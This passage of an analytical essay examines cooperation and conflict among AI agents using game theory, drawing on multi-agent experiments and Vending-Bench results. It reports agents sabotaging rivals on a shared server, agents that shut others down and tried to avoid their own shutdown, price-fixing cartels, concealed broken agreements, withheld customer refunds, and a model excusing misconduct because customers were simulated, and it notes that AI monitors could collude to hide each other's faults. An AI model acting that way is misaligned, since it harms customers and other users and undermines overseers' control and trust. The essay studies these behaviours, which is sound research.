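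Learning from what others have written doesn't rule out self-interest. Barrie and Törnberg point out that economics students are more likely than other people to reach equilibrium in coordination games. A student who cooperates because they have read that reciprocity is profitable is still self-interested. But an agent that would do the same thing whatever the payoffs were is not acting out of self-interest.

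One control is to change the payoffs while keeping the story the same. Two versions of the forager problem, for example, can begin with the same description of two hungry people and a bad season. If each forager needs 0.4 units of food, giving away half a unit saves the hungry one, but if each needs 0.6, it kills both. A model that responds to incentives should share in the first version and keep its food in the second, while a model that follows the story should act the same way in both. The opposite control is to change the story and keep the payoffs, as the extra sentence about a game did.

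Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising a known game is enough, because a model can recognize its structure under different names. They suggest inventing games that no model can have read about, or controlling what the training text includes. Researchers might also look inside a model for signs that it is drawing on a known game, though it is unclear how well this would work in simulations. Asking the model whether it recognizes the game is much easier, but a model can recognize a game without basing its choices on what it has read.

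DeepMind's reinforcement learners, which had not learned from any human text, also attacked each other more in the game Gathering when apples were scarce. Scarcity can therefore produce aggression without the influence of human stories. Testing whether it does so in a language model requires experiments on the language model itself.

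## Commercial AI agents with conflicting goals on servers and in markets

In the survival experiments, agents competed for the energy or power that kept them running. A commercial agent usually has a task from a user or company instead, and it may share a server or market with agents that work for someone else. Two such agents can conflict because their instructions are incompatible, even if neither needs anything for itself.

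### Three tasks on one server

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes an experiment in which three copies of the same Claude model had to rewrite one program on a shared server. Each copy was told to use a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others were there. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

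The program could end up in only one language, so at most one agent could do what its user had asked. Copies of every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage each other's work and defend their own. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four types:

| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out |
| Passivity | All but one agent stopped taking part |
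| Truce | All the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict |
| Not settled | The conflict was still going on after four hours |

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of its episodes. Most episodes with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

In some of Mythos 5's episodes, one agent locked the others out, then let them back in and agreed to a truce. An agent that cared only about its task would have had no reason to do this, since it could finish the task with its rivals locked out. These reversals suggest that the model was also acting on values from its training. In many successful episodes, agents of various models cleaned up the damage, apologized and asked for a human to step in.

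Self-interest partly explains another kind of truce. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to compare how well the program ran in each language and keep the version that performed best. Suppose finishing its task is worth 1 point to each agent and an endless fight is worth 0. A fair contest gives each of the three agents a one in three chance of winning, or a third of a point on average, so they should all prefer it to fighting. In one case, the agent working in the language Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, as a self-interested agent would.

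It is harder to explain why the losers then accepted the result and gave up their tasks. A loser that concedes gets 0, while one that resumes fighting can't do worse and might still win. Hobbes saw the same problem in promises that nobody enforces. The losers may have thought that more fighting was hopeless, but they may also have valued keeping an agreement or leaving their users with a working program.

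Anthropic suspects that successful truces depend on two abilities: considering how other agents will react, and judging when to stop and defer to a human. A self-interested agent would benefit from the first, but Anthropic wants its models to have the second for other reasons. The 98 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence that self-interest alone leads to peace.

Mythos 5 behaved much worse in an accident during Anthropic's internal use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that a faulty set-up sometimes started several agents working on maths problems in the same working directory. They shared files, tools and a limit on requests to an outside service. Many of the agents shut down others and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Anthropic observed only one such incident, and estimates that this behaviour occurred in less than one in 10,000 of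 the model responses it monitored.

Nobody had given these agents incompatible goals or told them to compete. Some of them mistakenly thought that an automatic safety filter was stopping their work. An agent that blames something else for the damage can't negotiate with its rival or make its help depend on how that rival behaves. One accident is little evidence of how often such conflicts occur, but it shows that the model's high rate of truces in a four-hour test doesn't carry over to every shared workspace.

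### Agents that make the same choice

Copies of a model often respond to a situation in the same way. When Anthropic asked 30 agents to build a computer game, 18 chose the same name for their first line of work. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time, which greatly reduced their rewards.

Two players that always make the same move can each get 3 points or 1 point, but never 5. If each agent knew this and chose accordingly, similarity would help them cooperate, but here they defected together. Anthropic attributes the result to conformity but doesn't give the payoffs or the number of rounds. If the agents knew which round would be the last, backward induction could also explain the defection.

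Similar choices caused more obvious trouble when agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

A simple model shows why agents might do this even if each reasoned well. Suppose that ten agents compete for places worth 100 points in total, and that each agent's share of the places equals its share of the requests. Sending a request costs k points. An agent that sends x requests while the others send X between them gets

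100x/(x + X) − kx.

This is highest when 100X/(x + X)² = k. If all ten agents send the same number of requests, X is 9x, and the condition becomes x = 9/k. Each agent sends 900 requests when k is 0.01 points per request, and 90,000 when k is 0.0001. In both cases, each agent spends 9 points to get places worth 10, although they could all have had the same places by sending one request each.

Agents send more requests when each one takes less effort, and an automated request takes almost none. So many requests waste nearly all the benefit of the places.

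Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on common rules, and says its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how inclined the model is to collaborate. Each agent would also have a strong incentive to break an agreement to send one request each. At 0.01 points per request, an agent that sent 100 while the other nine kept the agreement would get about 92 per cent of the places and lose only 1 point. The agents would need a way to detect and penalise whoever broke the rule.

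Agents can also avoid conflict by dividing things up. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building the computer game, with each group using a single model. Agents based on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 often made conflicting changes to the same files and then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly avoided this by having each agent work on its own files, much as the reinforcement learners harvested more sustainably behind walls. Only Sonnet 5 shared files extensively and still got most of its changes accepted. All these agents had a common goal, so their difficulties show that agents can fail to coordinate even without a conflict of interest.

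### Sellers that agree on a price

Anthropic also tested agents in a Bertrand game, where sellers of identical goods each set a price and customers buy from the cheapest. In a single round, self-interested sellers undercut each other until the price is barely above what the goods cost them. The game had three to eight agents, which all paid the same wholesale price and each had the goal of maximizing its own profit.

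When the agents could send private messages, one warned against a price war in the first round, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. Even without a direct way to communicate, they matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

These agents had no group goal, so this is better evidence for cooperation from self-interest than the truces on the server. Price matching can work like tit for tat, because everyone sees a price cut and can copy it in the next round. But copies of one model may also choose the same price because they reason alike. To tell the difference, an experimenter could make one seller cut its price and then raise it again, and see whether the others follow both changes.

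In another simulation, Vending-Bench Arena, agents operate competing vending machines. The test comes from Andon Labs, a company that studies how AI agents run businesses. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of a run in which three agents paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody charge less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

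Suppose that 300 people each buy one bottle a day from the cheapest machine, and that machines charging the same price share them equally. If every machine has enough stock, the daily figures are:

| Prices | Profit of the seller that undercuts | Profit of each other seller | Customers pay in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All charge $2.15 | None undercuts | $65 | $645 |
| One charges $2.14 | $192 | $0 | $642 |
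| All charge $1.51 | None undercuts | $1 | $453 |

In Axelrod's terms, R is 65, T is 192 and P is 1. If the others respond to any cut by charging $1.51 from then on, keeping the agreement is worthwhile when

w ≥ (192 − 65)/(192 − 1) ≈ 0.66.

With eight sellers and 800 customers, T rises to 512 and w must be at least 0.87. Larger groups find it harder to keep prices up because a seller that undercuts the others takes customers from more rivals. In a market that opens every day for a year, w is above both thresholds until the end is near.

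An agreement that all three sellers keep is cooperation as defined here. By not undercutting the others, each seller gives up $127 a day and saves the other two a total of $130. Customers would have saved the $3 difference if that seller had cut its price by a cent. Compared with a price war, the agreement transfers a total of $192 a day from customers to the three sellers.

Customers can lose more than the sellers gain. Someone willing to pay $2 for a drink buys one at $1.51 but not at $2.15. The drink costs $1.50 to supply, so when that person walks away, nobody gets the 50 cents of possible benefit.

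The prisoner's dilemma leaves out this kind of harm because its payoff table includes only the players. In Tucker's story, silence is the best outcome for the two accomplices, but the table omits whoever they harmed. A proof that cooperation among sellers is stable may therefore also show that customers will keep overpaying. Competition law deliberately makes such cooperation harder, and in this market defection keeps prices low.

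*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) describes a simulation in which an agent joined an agreement and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent. Futurism reported that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, had formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, also in an Andon Labs simulation.

### A contest where only relative profit counts

The Arena gives agents a reason to break these agreements. The agents run their machines at the same location for a simulated year and can email one another. In the version Anthropic describes, each agent is instructed to maximize its profits relative to its competitors'. The instructions also state that only the most profitable agents will continue after the year and the others will be shut down.

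A goal of relative profit changes the game. If each player in the prisoner's dilemma wants to maximize its own points minus the other's, the payoffs become:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 0, 0 | −5, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, −5 | 0, 0 |

Mutual cooperation is now no better than mutual defection. Repeating the game doesn't help, because one player's gain in any round is the other's loss. Two agents that took this goal literally would have no reason to keep a price agreement, though either might propose one in order to break it. Sol's one-cent cut is consistent with this behavior.

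With three agents, two can still gain by working together against the third. In one message that Andon Labs quotes, Opus 4.8 told a competitor that Opus and another seller had deeper reserves and would outlast the competitor in a price war, then asked it to return to the agreed price. Opus was threatening punishment, as in the repeated games, but also warning that two rivals would act together.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports five Arena runs in which Fable 5 competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, while GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 still finished behind both.

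Andon Labs then ran other business simulations, in which Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a difference at least that large in either direction would arise by chance about 10 per cent of the time. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, but the share of its messages that proposed coordination was also more than twice as large.

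Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, which didn't intervene in the Arena. So the same model made peace in nearly all its conflicts on the server and was the only one to start cartels in a market. Both are cooperation between agents, and its training may incline it to look for agreements whether or not they are good for anyone else.

### Broken agreements and unpaid refunds

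In July 2026 Andon Labs published Arena results for Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi one. A model that made more agreements had more to break, so these counts don't show which model was least likely to keep an agreement.

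At least one of the betrayals was hard to detect. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that Opus 5 abandoned an agreement with Kimi and didn't reveal this for a week, while both rivals undercut Kimi. Retaliation deters a betrayal much less if it comes a week late. In the example with three sellers, the one that undercuts earns $192 a day until the others react, so it would earn $1,344 in seven days, compared with $455 if it kept the agreement.

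Opus 5 also offered its competitors wholesale discounts if they followed its retail prices, according to TechFeed. Fable 5 had planned something similar to make a rival depend on it for supplies. The supplier can withdraw the discount, so this kind of arrangement doesn't rely on trust or retaliation.

Some press reports make Opus 5's betrayals look more profitable than they were. TechRepublic and Vending Times (2026) both give $11,182 as its average balance in the competition, but that figure comes from Vending-Bench 2, in which an agent runs a business without competing models. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes that benchmark's headline score as an average over five runs. In the Arena, Opus 5 broke the most agreements but came second. TechFeed gives average balances there of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi.

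Because the year has a known end, backward induction predicts that selfish agents who reason perfectly won't keep any agreement, even if they want absolute profit. The agents made agreements anyway. Sol broke its price floor as soon as the others had accepted it, so the approaching end can't explain that betrayal.

The end of the year has a clearer effect on refunds. Fable 5 withheld one because its run was nearly over. A shop might pay a refund to keep a customer, but that reason disappears once the customer has no time left to return.

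If customers never respond to bad treatment, an agent may conclude long before the last day that it gains nothing by paying refunds. Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs. In one run, it reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money and tokens, since there was no clear penalty.

Sol paid $655 in refunds over the same six runs and still won. The refunds averaged about $109 a run, or 1.5 per cent of its average balance, so honesty towards customers cost it little. If customers couldn't reward a seller for paying refunds, the payments are better evidence of a trained habit than of self-interest.

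### Penalties that agents expect

Andon Labs concludes that when Opus 4.8 declined to do something unethical, it seemed to be afraid of the consequences. In one case it turned down a price agreement as risky and probably against the rules. In another, it considered whether a competitor might report it, decided that the simulation allowed price coordination, and went ahead. The older Sonnet 4.5 had more often given ethical reasons for declining.

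Hobbes expected a common power to produce this kind of restraint. The restraint also disappears if agents learn that the power never acts. In the Arena runs with Opus 5, agents could report problems to management, but every message got the same automated reply and led to no action. Opus 5 recognized at one point that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed similar arrangements anyway.

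Fable 5's behavior is harder to interpret. It called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered presenting it as market stabilization. It refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs pushed it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids whatever an observer would most easily detect, since informal price agreements are harder to spot than fraud. That would be self-interested, but the model may instead have learned in training to treat fraud as more serious. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by making price-fixing easy to detect and fraud hard to detect.

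### Knowing that the customers aren't real

Fable 5 sometimes justified bad behaviour by noting that it was in a simulation. It once reasoned that it could skip paying a customer because customers were only part of the simulation. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson discussed this problem in a talk summarized by AI Engineer (2026). Such a test may show only how an agent behaves when it thinks nobody can get hurt, rather than how it would treat a real customer.

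This awareness could bias the results in either direction. An agent that sees the Arena as a game may act more ruthlessly than it would in a real market, as people do in board games, while one that suspects its character is being tested may behave better than usual. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more likely than many recent Claude models to consider that it might be in a test. When researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to reduce this awareness, its behaviour didn't change dramatically. This is somewhat reassuring about Anthropic's own tests, but the Arena runs didn't include those adjustments, and in them the model openly used the simulation as an excuse.

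The Arena instructions may matter at least as much. Agents are told that the others are competitors and that all but the most profitable face shutdown, and their only goal is relative profit. A real company would usually also want its agent to obey the law and keep its customers. Agents that cheat in the Arena may be following their instructions closely, and the results can't show what they would do with a broader goal.

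Andon Labs has also given agents real businesses to run, including a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Their customers can complain, leave bad reviews or stop coming, so an agent that treats customers well might be doing so out of self-interest.

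## Programs that can read each other before they act

A price agreement lasts only if sellers can respond after somebody breaks it. Agents that could tell beforehand who was going to cooperate wouldn't need a later round in which to respond. The philosopher David Gauthier built a theory of morality on this possibility in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He compared a plain maximizer, who always does whatever is best for itself, with a "constrained maximizer", who cooperates with those it expects to cooperate and defects against everyone else. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* outlines the argument in two steps. First, it is rational to become constrained, because constrained agents do best in dealings with each other. Second, once an agent has become constrained, it is rational for it to act that way.

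### How well agents have to judge each other

Whether constraint pays depends on how often agents judge each other correctly. Suppose that two players meet for a single round with the standard payoffs, and that a constrained player recognizes its partner's type with probability d. It cooperates if it thinks the partner is constrained and defects otherwise. Two constrained players sometimes misjudge each other, so each can end up with any of the four payoffs. These are the averages:

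| | against a constrained player | against a plain maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained player earns | 1 + 3d − d² | d |
| Plain maximizer earns | 5 − 4d | 1 |

If d is 0.8 and half the population is constrained, constrained players average 1.78 points and plain maximizers 1.4. In that population, constrained players score higher as long as d is above about 0.68. That threshold rises to 0.86 if one player in ten is constrained, and to 0.98 if one in a hundred is. The first constrained players therefore need to judge other players very accurately, unless they mostly meet each other.

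A plain maximizer could do better still by looking constrained. A constrained partner trusts a perfect imitator as often as it trusts a genuinely constrained player, so the imitator averages 1 + 4d points against that partner. At d = 0.8 that is 4.2, while a genuinely constrained player gets 2.76. Both sides then have a reason to improve, constrained players at spotting imitators and imitators at avoiding detection. Gauthier's argument doesn't show which side would win, a weakness it shares with the models of visible preferences.

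Critics have also attacked the second step. Once the partner has decided to cooperate, defecting still earns 5 instead of 3, so it may be rational to become constrained but irrational to act on the constraint. A computer program avoids this problem if its owner can't change it after the other player has read it.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), players submit programs that choose their moves, and each program can read the other's text before it moves. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, credits Preston McAfee (1984) and J. V. Howard (1988) with describing this program earlier.

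Suppose Column submits this program. If Row submits the same one, both cooperate and Row gets 3. If Row submits anything else, Column's program defects, so Row gets 1 at best. Neither player gains by changing programs, so both cooperate even in a single round. The usual argument for defecting no longer applies because Row's choice affects Column's move, unlike in the ordinary dilemma.

The players don't need to meet again, so w doesn't matter. In the donation game, matching programs can sustain cooperation whenever b is greater than c, even if a famine has raised c to 95 per cent of b and neither player expects to survive the week. But something has to guarantee that the program a player shows is the one that runs. Tennenholtz meets this requirement by assuming a computer that runs both programs.

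Tennenholtz also proved that programs of this kind can support any outcome that gives each player at least what it can secure alone. This is the folk theorem's result, but without repeated play. For example, matching programs could make Row always cooperate and Column cooperate only 40 per cent of the time, and defect if either player changes the text. Row averages 1.2 points and Column 4.2, but Row would get at most 1 by submitting a different program.

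Permanent defection remains an equilibrium too, as Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) note in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. If Column's program always defects, Row can't do better than defect. But defection is easier to displace here than in Axelrod's model. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors loses a point in the first round of every game, whereas a program that cooperates only with its copies gets 1 from each defector, like everyone else, and 3 whenever it meets a copy. If reading other programs doesn't lower its score, this program needs no minimum share of the population to do better than the defectors. If reading an opponent's program takes 0.1 points off its score, more than 5 per cent of its games have to be with copies.

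### Looking for a proof

Exact matching is fragile. In a podcast interview, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld pointed out that an extra space would be enough to make two such programs defect, as would writing "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" instead of "if they are the same, cooperate, otherwise defect". Players who write their programs separately would almost never cooperate.

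Looser tests of the opponent's text are easier for a defector to pass. In a tournament held around 2014, many programs checked whether the opponent's text contained a particular word. Oesterheld recalls that the winner included the words they checked for and defected anyway.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, proposed judging a program by what it will do. Their FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. As long as its rules of proof allow no false conclusions, no other program can exploit it.

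It is less obvious what happens when FairBot meets its copy, since each seems to be waiting for the other. A result in logic called Löb's theorem settles the question:

1. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with its copy.
2. If there is a proof of P, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. Anyone can prove this much by reading FairBot's code.
3. According to Löb's theorem, if one can prove that "if P has a proof, then P is true", one can prove P itself.
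4. So P has a proof. Both programs find it, and both cooperate.

The argument doesn't depend on the programs' exact code, so two versions in different programming languages can cooperate. A real program has to stop searching for proofs at some point, but Barasz and colleagues note that the result still holds if the program can check long enough proofs.

FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, so these programs can spread by chance and allow defectors to invade, as can happen with tit for tat. If searching for proofs lowers a program's payoff at all, unconditional cooperators do slightly better than FairBot. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this problem by cooperating only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a constant defector. An owner who switched to unconditional cooperation to avoid the search would then get 0 against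 PrudentBot.

### Running the other program

A program can also predict another program by running it. But if each program starts by simulating the other, every simulation starts another, and neither program ever reaches a decision. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that cooperates without simulating with a small probability, ε, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move.

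Suppose that both players submit this program with ε = 0.1, so that it cooperates outright whenever it draws a random number below 0.1. Row's side might go like this:

1. Row's program draws 0.62, so it simulates Column's program.
2. The simulated Column draws 0.35, so it simulates Row's program.
3. The simulated Row draws 0.04 and cooperates outright.
4. The simulated Column copies that move and cooperates.
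5. Row's real program copies the simulated Column and cooperates.

Column's real program runs its own chain of simulations, which may be longer or shorter. Every chain eventually ends in cooperation, and each program above it copies that move, so both players always cooperate. Each real program sets off (1 − ε)/ε simulations on average, which is nine when ε = 0.1.

Against a constant defector, the program cooperates a tenth of the time. The defector averages 5 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.4 points, less than the 3 it could get by cooperating. A program that defects only occasionally is harder to deter. To deter it under the standard payoffs, ε, the chance of cooperating unconditionally, can be at most 1/3. The same limit applies to generous tit for tat, which similarly cooperates after some defections.

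Oesterheld's later note shows that his program also cooperates with FairBot and, if PrudentBot's second test allows for the occasional outright cooperation, with PrudentBot. The four programs respond to different partners as follows:

| | Exact copy | Same rule in different words | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
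| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Simulation, ε = 0.1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects 90% of the time |

Simulation becomes harder with three players. If each program simulates the two others, then at ε = 0.1 every simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average, and the process may never end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, fix this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which determine in advance how deep the simulations go. They prove that without shared random numbers, simulation can't support every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can.

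### Language models as readers and writers

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' code. Such a model can mispredict what a program will do, so Gauthier's question about detection rates applies here too.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models understand strategies written as code. They collected 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked models whether each one would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed the comments and any class names that hinted at the strategy, and 84 per cent when they scrambled all the names in the code. Models did worse on programs that made random choices.

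In the example above, a d of 0.88 would give constrained players the higher payoff once they made up about 8 per cent of all players. That comparison favours the models because nobody wrote the 239 programs to fool a reader. The test also didn't measure whether a program would retaliate, so it can't distinguish reciprocators from players who always cooperate.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs for each other to read. Each pair of programs played ten rounds, then both agents saw the results and each other's code and could rewrite their own. Each run repeated this cycle ten times, and each pairing had ten runs. The researchers told some agents only to maximize their payoff, others to maximize it without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive where it helped.

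All three types of agent earned the most against the agents that avoided deception. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call the exploitation of those agents moderate, and the deceivers did not substantially outscore their opponents. But readable code may have done little to limit the exploitation. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first of the ten games and much less afterwards, as the agents switched to simple variants of tit for tat. The later programs relied mostly on the history of play, as Axelrod's did.

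Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average payoffs to calculate which types would spread under selection. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of only agents that avoided deception was stable, and so was a population of only deceivers. In a second game, in which players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's, the plain payoff maximizers took over. The prisoner's dilemma result only weakly supports the thesis, because the stable cooperators were instructed not to exploit anyone. The researchers also mention an earlier experiment in which reinforcement learners that could see each other's strategies did not converge on cooperation, so readability doesn't guarantee that agents will find the cooperative equilibrium.

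Agents often have only partial information about each other. They might be able to put test questions to another model, or know only that it comes from the same company. Duclaux and colleagues varied how much programs could learn about their opponents in the prisoner's dilemma. The more they could learn, the more cooperation was possible in equilibrium, and the more of it emerged when successful programs multiplied. These were formal programs, so the result doesn't show that language models would respond the same way. Duclaux and colleagues see this cooperation as a danger when AI systems are used to check each other, because two systems that should report each other's faults could agree to stay silent. The payoff table doesn't include the people this would harm, as with the sellers' cartel.

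### Reading a neural network

Having a neural network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its responses, is very different from being able to read a short program. Exact matching still works, because a computer can compare two files of weights without analysing either network. But Cooper and colleagues say it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what a large network will do.

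Simulation looks more promising because it only requires running the network. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that simulating an AI agent could make trust easier, and they study games in which a player gives up some payoff to do so. For a language-model agent, that loss could be large. In the Energy Society, a small model uses 30 units of energy per 1,000 tokens, so nine simulations of that length would use 270, more than half the reward for a medium job. Raising ε to 1/3 would cut the average to two simulations, but an agent that always defects would then get help a third of the time without giving any.

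A simulation also has to match the real agent. A language-model agent's behaviour depends on its instructions, memory and tools as well as its weights, and a company may not want to show these to a competitor. The agent must also be unable to tell that it is being simulated. Oesterheld's program receives the same input whether or not the run is real, so it can't behave differently in a simulation. A language model may notice small differences, and Fable 5 used the fact that its customers were simulated as an excuse to treat them badly. A model could therefore act like Gauthier's imitator, cooperating in every simulation and defecting in the real encounter.

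Alternatively, the network can write a short program that makes the final decision, as in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment. The other side can then read the program without having to understand the network. In the interview, Oesterheld gives the example of a charity that publishes the code it uses to decide how much to donate to other charities. This works well for decisions that a few rules can cover, such as matching a donation. It would be much harder to write such a program for the three agents on Anthropic's server, which had to work out who was interfering with them before they could agree on anything.

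## What changes when agents can be copied, paused and restored

Agents that can't read each other's programs have to rely on meeting again and remembering what happened. A person or a vampire bat has one body for life, so its partners know whom to repay or avoid. A company can run a thousand copies of an AI agent, pause it overnight, restore it from last week's backup or register it under a new name. Each of these affects at least one term in the condition for tit for tat, w ≥ c/b.

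### Recognising a cheat

In the donation game, suppose that a tit-for-tat player recognises a past defector with probability q at each meeting. If it doesn't recognise the defector, it treats it as a newcomer and cooperates. Someone who always cooperates with this player expects (b − c)/(1 − w) in total. Someone who always defects gets b in the first round, and b again in every later round in which the partner fails to recognise it, for a total of

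b + (1 − q)bw/(1 − w).

Multiplying both totals by 1 − w leaves b − c for the cooperator and b − wqb for the defector. Cooperation therefore does at least as well when

wq ≥ c/b.

An agent that defects once saves c now but loses b next time if there is a next time (probability w) and the partner knows who defected (probability q). If b is three times c, wq must be at least 1/3 to remove the gain from defecting. When w is 0.9, a q of 0.3 is too low (wq = 0.27), but a q of 0.5 is enough (wq = 0.45). When w is 0.5, q must be at least 2/3.

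For an AI agent, w depends on whose future it cares about. An agent told to finish one task has no stake in later runs, even if the same model carries them out. But the company that owns it may deal with the same suppliers every day for years. If the agent pursues the company's long-term profit, it has a reason to keep its word even in the last minute of a run. If it cares only about that run's score, it is in the same position as the vending agent that withheld a refund because the year was nearly over. Pausing an agent need not lower w if the agent values a point next month as much as a point today.

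Erasing memory changes q. If an owner wipes a tit-for-tat player's memory, it can no longer retaliate for earlier defections. If an owner restores a defector from a copy saved before the betrayal, the victim still remembers the betrayal, but the defector does not and can sincerely deny it. A victim that wants to deter further betrayals should therefore keep its records under the owner's name, since the owner decides which version runs next.

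### The price of a new name

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses a version of this problem that arose on auction sites and internet forums, where people could escape a bad reputation by registering under a new name. In the model, a large population plays a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, and everyone can look up the history of any name. After each round, a fraction α of the players leaves and is replaced by newcomers, so w = 1 − α.

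If names are permanent, players can refuse to help anyone who broke the rules in the previous round. Everyone then cooperates as long as α is at most 1/2, which is the condition above with q = 1. If players can change names freely, a defector can return under a new name as a trusted newcomer, so q is effectively 0.

The players could respond to any defection by all defecting forever. That would deter cheating, but one mistake or one malicious player would end cooperation for everybody. Friedman and Resnick found a more robust arrangement, in which newcomers cooperate with established players, who sometimes defect against them. A cheat that changes its name is treated as a newcomer again.

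To see how often established players must collect, let d be the share of meetings with newcomers in which they do, and ignore mistakes. Cheating gains 1 point. In the next round, the cheat meets an established player with probability 1 − α and loses 2 points if that player collects. It meets another newcomer with probability α, and misses the extra point it could have collected from that newcomer under its old name. Its expected loss is 2d(1 − α) + dα, or d(2 − α), but only if it is still in the game. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

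d ≥ 1/((1 − α)(2 − α)).

How much this costs the population depends on how long players stay:

| Average stay | Newcomers' meetings with established players in which they pay | Payoff compared with full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 rounds | 51% | 99.5% |
| 10 rounds | 58% | 94.7% |
| 4 rounds | 76% | 85.7% |

If more than about 38 per cent of players leave each round, dues can't deter cheating even if established players collect them every time. Friedman and Resnick also proved that, in a large population with occasional mistakes and moderate turnover, no other equilibrium does much better. Some mistreatment of newcomers is unavoidable when players can freely take new names. This mistreatment would fall heavily on agents that a company creates for one job and then deletes, because they would never become established.

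An entry fee avoids the wasted defections, but it works badly when some players are much richer than others. If players stay for ten rounds on average, a place in the game is worth about 10 points. If a rich player minds losing a unit of money only a hundredth as much as a poor player does, the fee must be about 111 units to stop the rich player from cheating. A poor player who values each unit at one point would not pay that much for a place worth about 10 points. Among AI agents, a fee high enough to deter a large company would keep out small users.

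Friedman and Resnick therefore proposed giving each participant one permanent pseudonym for each setting. An intermediary would check who was applying, but encryption would prevent it from learning which pseudonym the applicant used. This works for people because an intermediary can tell one person from two. It is less clear what counts as one participant when an agent has a thousand copies. If each copy gets its own pseudonym, a company that cheats under one can start again under another. If the owner gets a single pseudonym for all of them, one dishonest copy damages the reputation of the other 999, which gives the owner a reason to keep them honest.

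### When running out isn't fatal

In most of the food-sharing models, an individual that falls below the survival threshold dies. An AI agent that runs out of credit may just stop until someone pays for more. Pausing instead of dying makes relationships last longer but makes help less valuable.

Suppose that a gift costs the giver the equivalent of 1.5 days of life and saves a forager who would otherwise live for another 20 days. Then b is 20 and c/b is 0.075. An agent with 20 days of work ahead of it might restart after two days anyway, when its owner tops up the account. If each day of delay counts as a lost day, a rescue is worth only 2 days to it, and c/b rises to 0.75. (An agent that didn't mind waiting would gain nothing.)

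But restarting also makes two agents more likely to meet again. If each has a 10 per cent chance of running out between meetings, the probability of another meeting, w, is 0.81 when running out is final and can be close to 1 when both always restart. Reciprocity still becomes harder in this example, because neither agent loses much if the other refuses to help. The required q rises from about 0.09 to at least 0.75.

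Savings have a similar effect. An agent can't save an unused hour on a computer chip, but it can save or sell the credit that pays for one. An agent with savings can get through a bad week alone, like the simulated households that lived off their stores during brief shortages. Giving away credit is a loss for an agent that could have sold it or was told to earn as much money as possible.

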